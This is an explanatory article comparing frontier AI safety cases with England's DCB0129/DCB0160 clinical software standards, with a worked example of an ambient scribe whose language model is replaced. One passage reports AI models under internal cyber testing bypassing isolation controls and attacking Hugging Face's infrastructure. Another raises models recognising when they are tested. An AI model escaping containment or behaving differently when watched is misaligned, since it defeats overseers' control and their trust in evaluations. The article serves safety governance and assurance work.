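# Keeping AI safety cases valid as models are updated and redeployed

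## What is a safety case, and how does it go out of date?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a particular system is safe enough to use for a given purpose in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write safety cases to win a regulator's approval before they build or run anything. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have begun to use them too. One difficulty is that a safety case describes one system in one setting, as people understood it on one date, whereas AI developers keep retraining their models, connecting them to new tools and offering them to new users. England's health service has a similar problem with hospital software and manages it with two standards, DCB0129 for the makers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that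 put it into use.

Safety cases were formally introduced to the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere in energy, petrochemicals and transport, firms still assured safety by following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave firms little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases made firms responsible for that assessment. The defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries later adopted them, based more on professional opinion than on measurement. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and some critics say they create false confidence.

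The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted the idea of a safety case in its research in 2024, starting from the definition in a Ministry of Defence standard. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written something similar into their plans for more capable models. The results so far are partial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) in eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star".

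### The four parts, and why scope matters most

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines what "safe enough" means. In their example, risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. They expect early AI safety cases to use vaguer objectives. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together would show it has been met. The evidence supports the smallest of these claims, and includes test results, expert judgements and records of how the developer trained the model.

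Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. This distinguishes a safety case from a checklist. A developer can run every recommended test and still have no safety case if nobody has explained why passing them means the system will not do serious harm.

A safety case's scope is the set of conditions under which the rest of the case holds. Buhl and colleagues propose that a developer specify the system and its safeguards, who can access it and how, how long the case is valid, and what it assumes, for instance that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). The developer would also list which changes the case already allows for and which require a new one. In their sketch for a hypothetical model, the case allows for a certain amount of further training and a year of expected improvement in prompting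 and in scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. If changes exceed those allowances, the developer must write a new case.

English health IT uses the same idea. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (DCB0129, 2018) is for the people responsible for safety when a manufacturer develops or modifies a product. The safety case report, which sets out the case, covers a given application in a given environment at a defined point in the system's lifecycle. Unless a case has such limits, nobody can tell whether it has expired.

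Hospital software has a fairly definite purpose, but a frontier model will attempt almost any request from almost anyone, so its safety case has to either cover an enormous range of uses or exclude most of them. Buhl and colleagues think that developers of more capable systems may have to write separate cases for specific applications instead of one general case.

### A small example

Take the claim that a model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked it through in a notation with three elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something observable, such as a test score. An argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim above it. (Buhl and colleagues use "argument" more loosely, for the whole hierarchy of claims.)

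The top-level claim is "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can test that directly, so the first argument splits it into specific dangers, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically minded non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim then becomes that the model cannot raise this person's ability to that of the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

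Nobody will test that claim on a real power grid either, so the next argument replaces the claim about real attacks with one about capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a hidden string of characters in a practice system. The evidence at the bottom of the safety case is that the model scored below the apprentice's level on these exercises.

Each of these steps depends on an assumption. Splitting up the top claim works only if the list of dangers includes every important one. Using exercises in place of real attacks works only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. That last condition is demanding because it can require giving the model tools and fine-tuning it (training it further, which changes its weights and can change its behaviour).

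Goemans and colleagues write specific reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters, into the safety case. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model happens to fail, or a hostile state might have better training data than the testers and so get more capability out of the same model. A low test score is weak evidence of safety if a defeater remains unanswered.

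The example is itself out of date. In 2024 developers mostly relied on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it is not capable of the harm. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. For models like those, a developer has to make a harder argument, either that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model will reliably decline to do it. The old claim is still a useful example because it is easy to see what would invalidate it.

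### Three ways a safety case expires

A safety case most obviously goes out of date when somebody changes the system. In health care, the professional body IPEM notes in its *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024) that developers often extend software, and recommends deciding again whether a program counts as a medical device when it gains new functions. If an app that displays blood results gains a feature that suggests a dose, for example, it can hurt a patient in a way that the old version could not.

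For the AI equivalent, suppose the developer in the cyber example tested its model in plain conversation and later gave it a web browser and a command line. The old score is still accurate for the original setup, but that setup is no longer in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, retraining, refreshed data and wider tool access among the changes that invalidate static evidence. "Invalidate" is a little strong, because the claim may well still be true after the change, but until someone checks, the old test gives no good reason to believe it.

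A safety case can also go out of date when the software stays the same but its use or surroundings change. Concentric Health makes an application for recording patients' consent to treatment, and its *Clinical safety case report* notes that two of the product's hazards (potential sources of harm) apply only in certain deployments. A hospital that moves to one of those deployments takes on hazards that its earlier assessment could properly leave out.

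An AI developer does something similar, on a larger scale, when it first offers a model through its own servers and then publishes the weights. The cyber template relies partly on watching for new kinds of attack and taking the model offline if the argument fails, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. Smaller moves can also affect the argument. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different protections for models in research, internal deployment and external deployment, so an argument that rests on the protections of one stage does not automatically carry over to the next.

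A safety case can also go out of date when people learn something new, even if the system and its surroundings haven't changed. Suppose a hospital investigates a near miss and finds that clinicians routinely click past a warning. If the maker had counted on that warning as its main risk control (a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe), the safety argument has lost much of its support.

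On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards and bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. Any developer whose safety argument relied on similar isolation now had a reason to re-examine it, even if its own models had not changed.

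New knowledge can put a safety case out of date even without an accident. For example, someone may post a jailbreak on social media. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine a response team going back to the case from the model's release to see whether it covered that possibility. Developers may also discover that a test measured the wrong thing. Among the limitations in its risk report, Anthropic lists the possibility that "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more common than the company believes. If so, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence about behaviour in use.

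An argument that fails in this way was often wrong from the start, and people only discovered the error later. This kind of expiry is the hardest to catch with routine checks. A version number will show that the model has changed, and access records may show that its use has changed, but neither will reveal a new attack invented outside the company.

### Missing, outdated and poor cases

When people complain that a system lacks a valid safety case, they may mean that the case is missing because nobody ever made one. They may mean that it is outdated, because the argument was sound only for an earlier version, use or state of knowledge. Or they may mean that it is current but poor, because it describes today's system accurately but its evidence does not support its claim.

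In the cyber example, a developer that publishes test scores without explaining why they imply safety has no safety case. If the scores date from before the model was given a browser, the case is outdated. If the developer tested last week's release with the browser, but used exercises that look nothing like a real attack, the case is current but poor. An auditor can find missing cases by counting documents and many outdated ones by comparing dates and versions, but finding a poor one requires a competent person with time to read it.

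Safety engineers dismiss a case that sits untouched after approval as "shelf-ware", and a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the firm had already decided as "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues worry that frontier AI is drifting towards paper safety, although they grant that the testing is rigorous. They object that developers tend to examine a finished model, find no serious problem and base their safety argument on that. An aircraft engine maker, by contrast, argues from design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one part of the argument.

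More frequent updating would not answer that objection, whether or not it is right. A developer could rerun the same tests after every release and still have a poor safety case, even though it was always up to date. An excellent case can also go out of date, since an argument about last year's model provides little evidence about this year's.

### The maker and the deploying organisation

The maker of a system and the organisation that deploys it, such as a hospital, usually each hold some of the information that keeps the safety case current. In English health IT, each has its own duties, which the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* summarises. The maker tells deploying organisations about the residual risk (what remains after the risk controls) and any controls it is leaving to them. The deploying organisation assesses those controls and puts them in place in its own environment. Concentric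 Health publishes a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, which a hospital fills in to add its own evidence to the company's report.

The division exists because the maker knows what changed in the code, while the hospital knows which staff use the product and on which wards. Either can unknowingly undermine the other's safety argument by making a change.

Frontier AI has more parties and looser connections between them. In its October 2026 policy proposals, OpenAI distinguishes between the developers of models, the companies that host and run them, and the deployers that serve models or applications to end users. One firm may fill all three roles, but often it does not. Lee and colleagues describe how a business can build an application on another company's model and assess the combination, only for the model to change without notice. The business has changed nothing itself,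 and it may not know that its safety case describes a system it no longer runs.

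## What do England's health IT standards require when software changes?

Under DCB0129 and DCB0160, the maker and the deploying organisation have the same basic duty to reassess the software's risks when it changes. Each must do its own assessment, so a hospital that installs an update can't substitute the supplier's.

The NHS introduced the standards in 2009, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018 and deal only with harm to patients. The 2018 revision added medical devices, but the NHS says the standards exclude software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump, and medical software that isn't part of a health IT system. They do cover a drug-interaction checker inside a hospital's prescribing system, for example.

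Each standard consists of a specification and implementation guidance. The specification contains the requirements, as NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* explains, and the guidance interprets them and suggests ways to meet them. An organisation can choose how to meet the requirements, so it can disregard a suggestion in the guidance and still conform. Many requirements have the same number in both specifications.

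### The hazard log and the safety case report

Under requirement 3.3, each organisation must keep a hazard log, a record of a system's hazards and what has been done about them. A clinical safety officer (CSO), a registered clinician whom the organisation appoints to the role, must approve every version of the log.

Birmingham and Solihull Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020) includes an optional template for the hazard log. For each hazard, staff record a number, a description, the possible causes and the harm it could do to a patient. They rate the hazard's severity and likelihood and combine the two into a risk rating. They then list further risk controls under design, testing, training and changes to working practice, and rate the hazard again assuming those controls are in place.

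The template also marks each hazard as "open" while the supplier still has work to do on it, "transferred" when the supplier has finished but the trust has not, and "closed" when both have finished. The "transferred" status matters most after an update. If a supplier deals with a new hazard by telling trusts to retrain their staff, its own work is complete, but patients have no extra protection until the training happens.

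BSMHFT uses a filing cabinet to explain how the safety case relates to its report. The cabinet holds all the records, the safety case is how they are organised and cross-referenced, and the safety case report is what a person takes out to show how safe the system is at a given time. The case is supposed to develop throughout the system's life, while reports appear at milestones. Requirement 3.5 covers the reports, and the CSO must approve each of these too. The Birmingham trust issues a fixed copy of the hazard log with every report and keeps updating the working copy, so between reports the working copy may well be more current than the issued one.

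The maker must share its DCB0129 report with the deploying organisation. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, requires less disclosure. According to the NHS, a maker following that standard may keep its risk file private and disclose only the residual risks. A hospital with the full report can see why the maker thought a hazard was under control, and it needs to know this when an update changes a control.

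### What the maker and the hospital do after a change

Requirement 7.3 of DCB0129 obliges the maker of a health IT system to apply its risk management process to every modification, however small. For example, if the maker of a prescribing system changes the order of drug names in a menu, a doctor who is used to the old order might pick the wrong drug. The maker can keep the effort in proportion to the change, and it has to issue a new safety case report only if the clinical risk has changed.

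To find out whether the risk has changed, somebody has to do at least some analysis. A chart in BSMHFT's policy sets out the usual sequence from the deploying organisation's side:

1. The team defines the scope of the assessment and identifies hazards.
2. It estimates the risk from each hazard and decides whether the risk needs reducing.
3. If so, it looks for controls and judges whether the residual risk would be acceptable.
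4. If the residual risk is too high and no further control is practicable, the team weighs it against the clinical benefit.
5. If the benefit doesn't justify the risk, the organisation reconsiders the project. Otherwise it puts the controls in place, checks that the assessment is complete and deploys the system.

When a deployed system needs maintenance, the team returns to the appropriate point in the sequence. For the second half of step 1, NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* mentions hazard workshops and several formal methods. One is the "structured what-if technique", in which people work through the system asking what would happen if part of it went wrong or someone misused it.

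In the menu example, after analysing the change, the maker would need to write a new report only if it found that doctors had become more likely to choose the wrong drug. It would then have to write one even though the programmers had changed only a few lines of code. It makes sense for the rule to depend on risk, because the size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect on patients.

The maker judges both what is proportionate and whether the risk has changed. This is a weakness, because a maker that wants to avoid writing a report has an incentive to find that nothing important is different. The clinical risk management plan partly limits this problem. At the Birmingham trust, the plan states in advance how staff will estimate risk and what level they will accept, and the CSO approves it before use. That makes it harder to choose a lenient threshold after seeing the result, though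 a plan that was lenient from the start would still produce lenient assessments.

DCB0129 also has two record-keeping rules that tie the safety argument to particular software. Requirement 7.1.3 requires the maker to record the configuration of the system it releases, and 7.3.4 requires it to keep an audit trail of the versions and patches it has released for deployment. An investigator can use these records to see which version a report describes and what the maker has shipped since. If later releases haven't been assessed, the investigator has reason to ask for the missing assessments. Even if none are missing, the investigator still has to read the assessments to judge their quality.

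Makers also have to assess the third-party components in their products. BSMHFT says the original suppliers are unlikely to have assessed these components for use in health care, and that updates and patches to them can introduce risks. For example, the trust doesn't count Windows 10 as a health IT system, so Windows needs no safety case of its own, but a Windows patch could still disrupt a patient record system that runs on it. The trust's policy is to confirm that the supplier has considered third-party products, and to check how far the contract makes the supplier responsible for later patches. The trust also expects the supplier to maintain its safety case report and point out changes in the level of risk.

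This is the closest the standards come to the problem of a business whose application depends on another company's AI model. The arrangement works if the supplier finds out that the component has changed. A hospital's contract with the supplier can't guarantee that, because the component's maker is not a party to the contract.

When the modified product reaches the hospital, requirement 7.3.1 of DCB0160 imposes a nearly identical duty on the hospital under the heading of maintenance. The hospital may have configured the menu differently, trained its junior doctors with pictures of the old one, or connected the prescribing system to pharmacy software that the maker has never seen. BSMHFT therefore has its staff analyse new or affected interfaces as well as the change itself. A maker's finding that an update leaves the risk unchanged is useful evidence for the hospital, but it concerns the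 product in general.

### What happens after an incident

The rules on modification apply when somebody changes the software. When people learn something new about software that hasn't changed, the main provision is requirement 7.2.2. It obliges the organisation to assess how reported safety concerns and incidents affect the "on-going validity" of the safety case.

If a nurse reports that the system opened the wrong patient's record, engineers might correct the error within an hour. Someone would still have to check whether the hazard log included this hazard, whether the team had rated it correctly, and whether the safety case relied on a control that failed. If the maker had argued that a name banner at the top of the screen prevents such mix-ups, the nurse's report weakens that argument for every hospital that uses the product, including those where nothing has gone wrong.

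BSMHFT's incident log records one date for when staff made the situation safe with short-term controls and another for when they resolved it with permanent ones, along with the cause and the configuration of the affected system. The trust also re-examines the safety case if the case's assumptions about use prove wrong, or if a control doesn't bring the expected benefit. Evidence that clinicians routinely click past a warning would be enough to prompt this, even if no patient had been harmed.

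A manufacturer can reconsider its safety case in response to an incident only if it hears about it. NHS England advises general practices to report safety incidents to the manufacturer, to the body that commissions their services and through a national reporting service, because an incident can matter well beyond one practice. This depends on staff recognising that the software contributed to a problem and taking the time to report it. If they blame a wrong dose on a tired colleague, the incident won't reach the manufacturer and requirement 7.2.2 won't be triggered.

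### Who approves and who decides

The standards set three qualifications for a CSO, who must:

- be a suitably qualified and experienced clinician;
- hold a current registration with an appropriate professional body, such as the General Medical Council for doctors or the Nursing and Midwifery Council for nurses;
- know about risk management and how to apply it in clinical settings.

NHS England describes the Clinical Safety Officer (CSO) as a senior clinician with sufficient training in clinical safety and clinical risk management. At the Birmingham trust, training for the role includes a one-day workshop run by NHS Digital. None of NHS England's three qualifications concerns software engineering. A doctor or nurse is well placed to judge what a reordered drug menu might do on a busy ward, but the CSO has to rely heavily on what engineers say about a change to how a database handles two people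 editing a record at once.

The CSO approves the safety documents and makes sure people follow the risk management process. Top management in the deploying organisation decides whether to put the system into use and accepts the residual risk. At BSMHFT the director of nursing holds this authority, and decides after the CSO has reviewed the evidence, recommended whether the system is safe to deploy and raised any unacceptable risks.

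People often misunderstand this division, according to *The Clinical Safety Officer* by Safehand, a consultancy that sells clinical safety services. It stresses that the CSO is not personally accountable for clinical safety and that accountability always rests with top management. The confusion is understandable given definitions like the one in East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical IT Safety Policy* (2022), which makes the CSO "responsible for ensuring the safety" of the organisation's digital systems "through the application of clinical risk management". The first half of that definition, read alone, suggests that the CSO answers for everything. The full definition fits Safehand's account reasonably well, because it makes the CSO responsible for the risk management process and leaves management to answer for the decision.

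A drawback of this arrangement is that the person who best understands the clinical hazard can't stop the deployment. But managers who go ahead against the CSO's recommendation would struggle to claim afterwards that they weren't warned.

The maker's CSO approves the maker's documents and the hospital's CSO approves the hospital's, so the main outside check on the maker comes when the hospital reads the maker's report. Small organisations may struggle to review it well. NHS England accepts that a single general practice may have nobody with the expertise, and suggests that the practice ask its commissioning organisation or its primary care network (a group of local practices) for advice. The practice is still responsible for using the system safely.

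### When the use changes but the software does not

DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to define the system's environment and users (requirement 4.2.3). A hospital might state that ten administrators will use the system on desktop computers. But the maintenance requirement, 7.3.1, applies only to "modifications or updates of the deployed Health IT System". If two hundred nurses start using the same version on their phones, the original definition is no longer accurate, yet 7.3.1 does not clearly require the hospital to reassess.

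Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 4* (2025) calls this short-sighted. The firm reports that it regularly sees organisations expand or alter their use of a system in ways that could introduce new hazards, and gives eight examples. Not all of them fall equally far outside the requirement:

| What changes locally | Safehand's example | Is the deployed system itself different? |
|---|---|---|
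| Number of users | A pilot with 10 users becomes a deployment with 2,000 | No |
| Type of user | Clinicians start using a system that only administrators had used | No |
| Clinical setting | A system moves from ordinary wards to intensive care | No |
| Local processes | Staff adopt new ways of working or new escalation routes | No |
| User's device | Staff move from desktop computers to mobile devices | Possibly |
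| Infrastructure | Wired machines move to Wi-Fi | Possibly |
| Interfaces | The system receives data from new electronic sources | Probably |
| Configuration | The hospital uses new settings or content | Probably |

A hospital could reasonably treat a new interface or configuration as a modification of the deployed system, which 7.3.1 already covers. The gap is clearest in the first four rows, where the code and settings may all be unchanged.

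Changes in who uses a system and where they use it can affect its safety. A pilot might have ten users, often volunteers who know the system's quirks and can telephone the project team. A rollout to 2,000 users will include temporary staff on night shifts who missed the training. A control that relies on users knowing to check the second screen might work in the pilot but fail in the rollout. A delay of some minutes in displaying a result may be harmless on an ordinary ward but dangerous in intensive care, where staff adjust treatment from hour to hour.

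DCB0160 can sensibly be read as covering a planned move from ordinary wards to intensive care. The safety case for ordinary wards did not cover intensive care, so the move could count as a new deployment that needs its own assessment. This reading is less helpful when use grows gradually, because there is no particular day on which the pilot becomes a new deployment. NHS Digital also summarises DCB0160 as dealing with the risks of a "new or modified health IT system", which supports Safehand's narrower reading. The problem might eventually come to light under requirement 7.2.2, but only after somebody had reported a concern or an incident.

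The Birmingham policy goes further than the requirement. It requires staff to re-evaluate the safety case report if the system changes "or if its operating environment or clinical use is changed". That would cover both the growing pilot and the move to intensive care.

The Birmingham policy's line on changes of use may come from the official implementation guidance. The trust evidently drew on official wording elsewhere in the policy. Lay (2024), in slides for a webinar on clinical safety, quotes a sentence about the purpose of the safety case report from NHS Digital's 2016 guidance on DCB0129. The policy contains almost the same sentence, with "Executive" in place of "Top Management". One matching sentence doesn't establish that the line on changes of use also came from the guidance.

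Even if the guidance contains the line, it only partly answers Safehand. Guidance interprets the requirements without adding to them, so an organisation could ignore the advice and still satisfy the wording of 7.3.1. NHS England's regulatory guidance, in a neighbouring field, is more explicit and gives a "change in use" as one example of a significant change to a technology already on the market.

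Safehand proposes to extend 7.3.1 so that it applies to modifications, updates and "any changes to how the system is implemented". This would clearly cover a move to intensive care. It is less clear whether a growing number of users counts as such a change, and the wording sets no threshold. Read strictly, it could require an assessment whenever a ward adjusts its routine, so hospitals would have to apply the existing principle of proportionality to keep the work manageable. A hospital could also set its own limits when it first defines the users under 4.2.3, so that it knows in advance when to reassess. For example, it could state that the assessment holds for up to fifty trained users on two named wards.

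The consultancy has a commercial interest, since more reassessments would mean more work for firms like it, and it gives no figures on how often changes of use lead to harm. But its central criticism doesn't rest on the firm's experience, because anyone can confirm the gap by comparing 4.2.3 with 7.3.1.

A wider rule would help little if the safety team didn't hear about the changes. Safehand reports that some trusts put every change through a formal procedure, while in more relaxed organisations the safety team has to keep asking colleagues what they are planning. It therefore proposes a second requirement, under which both makers and health organisations would need a formal procedure for spotting in good time any changes that affect safety, telling the right people and assessing the risks.

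Some trusts already have a group that reviews changes to systems. ELFT has a change control board that reviews a system's configuration, development and deployment together with its safety case report, hazard log and safety events. The system's CSO must be a member. At BSMHFT, a trust-wide group approves or declines requests to change systems. These groups are good at catching changes that somebody has to request, but a ward manager can lend a login to the team next door without submitting a request, and the safety team may learn of it only by chance.

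### How binding the standards are

Official descriptions of the standards' legal force conflict. NHS Digital calls compliance mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and under NHS England's notice for DCB0129, makers "must comply". According to Safehand's *DCB 0160*, the Secretary of State for Health also described the standards as mandatory in a 2014 Commons debate.

NHS England's papers for its current review of the standards, on which it consulted until September 2026, give the most precise account of what the standards require. Currently, bodies that exercise a health or care function must "have regard to" the standards. In English law, this generally means that a body has to consider them properly and needs a good reason to depart from them, which is a weaker obligation than a duty to comply.

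Parliament has since amended section 250 of the 2012 Act, under which the NHS publishes the standards, to allow stronger duties. Section 95 of the Health and Care Act 2022, in force since 7 July 2025, replaced "have regard to" with "must comply". Section 121 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since 5 February 2026, allows IT providers to be required to comply as well. NHS England says the "have regard to" duty still applies to the 2018 versions of the standards, but it expects future revisions to use the new powers. A revised DCB0160 could therefore bind hospitals, and a revised DCB0129 could bind their IT suppliers.

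For now, makers have to meet DCB0129 largely because their customers require it. The NHS notes that buyers routinely check compliance during procurement, and a trust can write it into the contract. NHS England warns developers in its guidance that they will be unable to put a product on the market if it can't meet DCB0129. Under BSMHFT's policy, however, the trust can deploy a non-compliant system if it concludes from its own assessment that the benefits outweigh the risk to patients and the executive lead authorises it. The trust may then have to write the safety documents that the supplier should have provided.

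## How does health care handle AI tools that keep changing?

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. Many scribes use a general-purpose language model to write the draft. If another company makes that model, the scribe's most important component can change while the clinician's interface stays the same.

The example below follows such a change through DCB0129 and DCB0160. The supplier, the hospital and the test results are fictional, but the risk matrix is real. The hazard is that the note omits a medicine or contains an invented one. The charity Patient Safety Learning gives adding a medicine that nobody prescribed as one example of hallucination, in which an AI system produces information that has no basis in the conversation.

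### How the NHS scores a risk

For each hazard, staff choose a likelihood and a consequence, then read the score off a matrix. This one comes from the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Consequence | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
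| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The consequence rating depends on how many people the hazard could hurt and how badly. A severe injury from which one patient should soon recover is rated "considerable", one patient's death is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic".

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, so the organisation must eliminate the hazard or control it. A 3 is undesirable, and the organisation may accept it only if reducing the risk further is impractical. A 2 is tolerable when further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* advises aiming for 2 or lower.

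The matrix is coarse. In the "major" row, low and medium likelihood both score 3, so a harm could become several times more likely without changing the score. The likelihood categories also have no numbers ("medium" means only "possible"), so a team that has measured an error rate still has to decide which category it belongs in.

### The hazard log before the change

The hospital uses the scribe in its outpatient clinics. The entry below uses the layout of NHS Digital's 2020 safety case report for an interface between triage systems. That report lists a type and an owner for each control.

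| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note omits a medicine or contains an invented one |
| Causes | 1. Speech recognition mishears a drug name. 2. The language model drops a medicine when it condenses the transcript. 3. The language model adds a medicine. 4. The clinician approves the note without noticing |
| Possible harm | A later prescriber relies on the note and gives a dangerous combination of drugs |
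| Initial rating | Major, medium likelihood: score 3 |
| Design control (supplier) | The note links each medicine to the words in the transcript that mention it |
| Test control (supplier) | Each release must pass a test on recorded consultations |
| Process control (hospital) | The clinician checks and approves every note |
| Residual rating | Major, very low likelihood: score 2 |

The team chose "major" because the error could kill somebody. If the note leaves out a patient's blood thinner, the next doctor may prescribe a drug that interacts with it and causes a fatal bleed. The likelihood rating is for harm to a patient, which is much less likely than a wrong note because clinicians catch many errors and many others don't matter.

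This team rates the harm from a single wrong note, but one could argue for a harsher rating. A tired doctor's slip affects one patient, while a model that mishandles a particular drug may do so in every clinic that uses it. If the team counted all the resulting deaths together, the consequence would be catastrophic and the score could never fall below 3. The matrix's definitions don't specify whether to add up separate accidents with a common cause.

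### Replacing the language model

The model's maker announces that it will withdraw the old model in three months. The supplier picks a successor and gives the hospital six weeks' notice.

The supplier's safety team then goes through the causes and controls. The speech recognition software is the same, so cause 1 is unchanged. Causes 2 and 3 concern the language model, so the old evidence about them no longer applies. Cause 4 may also have changed, because mistakes in more fluent writing can be harder to spot. The supplier had treated the links to the transcript as a safeguard against the language model's errors, but the team notices that the model itself produces those links, so replacing it also changed part of the safeguard.

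Next, the supplier runs both models on the same 500 recorded consultations. The old model leaves a medicine out of six notes and adds an invented one to two notes. The new model leaves a medicine out of three notes and adds an invented one to seven. The total rises only from eight errors to ten, and the rise in inventions could be luck. If the models were equally prone to inventing medicines, chance would split nine inventions at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. But when the team reads the seven notes, it finds that five came from consultations in which the patient had talked about a relative's tablets. That pattern is more informative than the count because it points to a specific fault.

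The supplier can't retrain a model it doesn't own, so it rewrites the instructions it gives the model and tests again on 500 fresh consultations. This time the model invents nothing. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that invents a medicine in one consultation in 170 would still have about a 5% chance of inventing none in 500. In a hospital with a thousand consultations a day, that rate would mean about six invented medicines.

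The old model's "very low" likelihood rating rested partly on two years of use without a serious incident. The new model has no such record, so the team raises the likelihood to "low", which brings the score to 3. The team then adds a control that requires the clinician, before saving the note, to confirm each medicine that is new to the patient's record. After trying this out with clinicians, the team returns the likelihood to "very low" and the score to 2.

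The supplier's CSO then reviews the log and approves it. In NHS Digital's 2020 report, the CSO's approval was a one-sentence statement that the safety work had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The supplier issues a new safety case report that identifies the new model and gives the test results, even though the residual score is 2 both before and after the change. The rule depends on whether the clinical risk has changed, and here the risk rose and came back down only because of a control that hospitals have to teach their staff to use. Such revisions can be quick. NHS Digital finished its 2020 report about eleven weeks after endorsing the previous one, and assessed a patch release separately in between.

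The hospital does its own reassessment, testing the new version on consultations with its own patients, including people with strong regional accents, and on the note templates its clinics have written. One template has a heading for current medicines, and the new model sometimes fills it in when nobody has mentioned any. The supplier could not have found this problem because it had never seen the template. The hospital rewrites the template, trains its clinicians on the confirmation screen and plans to audit 200 notes in the first month. Its CSO approves the updated log, and its management accepts the residual risk and lets the new version go live.

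### Moving the same software to an emergency department

Some months later, the hospital offers the scribe to its emergency department. This changes the hospital's log but not the supplier's, because the software is identical.

There are new causes. A paramedic, a nurse and a relative may all talk at once in a noisy department. If the patient is unconscious, the relative may be the only source for the list of medicines. The existing controls are weaker too. Doctors get interrupted while they check notes. When they can't open a patient's earlier record, every medicine looks new, so the confirmation screen appears so often that people stop reading it.

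The hospital rates the likelihood as medium. It then switches the scribe off in the resuscitation room and has a pharmacist check the medicines of every patient it admits. These controls reduce the likelihood to low, but the score stays at 3.

| Situation (severity major throughout) | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, old model | Very low | 2 |
| Outpatients, new model, old controls | Low | 3 |
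| Outpatients, new model, confirmation screen added | Very low | 2 |
| Emergency department, same software | Medium | 3 |
| Emergency department, local controls added | Low | 3 |

Management can accept a risk rated 3 only if reducing it further is impractical. Here the hospital could reduce it further by keeping the scribe out of the department or limiting it to patients with minor injuries. Management has to weigh those options against the scribe's benefits. According to NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, emergency departments in a study it sponsored saw 13.4% more patients per shift when they used scribes. That is a substantial gain, though it also gives each doctor more notes to check.

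### What NHS England says about updates and responsibility

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks deploying organisations to do the same DCB0160 work as in the example, and says users should review and approve every output before anyone acts on it.

NHS England advises organisations to put terms for software updates in the contract, plan for retraining staff, and review any change in functionality to see whether the product has become a medical device. A new language model may add no functions, so that review could easily miss it. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the medicines regulator, addresses model updates more directly. It asks boards to make sure their contracts let them manage changes and emerging risks, "including at AI model update milestones".

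The advice on monitoring may be even more useful. NHS England wants hospitals to collect and analyse their own performance data, independently of the manufacturer. If clinicians suddenly start correcting twice as many medicines, a hospital that tracks corrections has reason to suspect that the tool has changed, even if nobody announced it.

Responsibility stays mostly with the local organisation. NHS England warns that a trust may be liable for harm because it can't delegate its duty of care to patients, though it may be able to take action against the supplier. The national registry of scribe suppliers, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, had 30 entries at its last published count. But the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, leaving all assurance to the local organisation.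 In May 2026 NHS England was still promising example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes, so hospitals were writing entries like the one above without an official example to follow.

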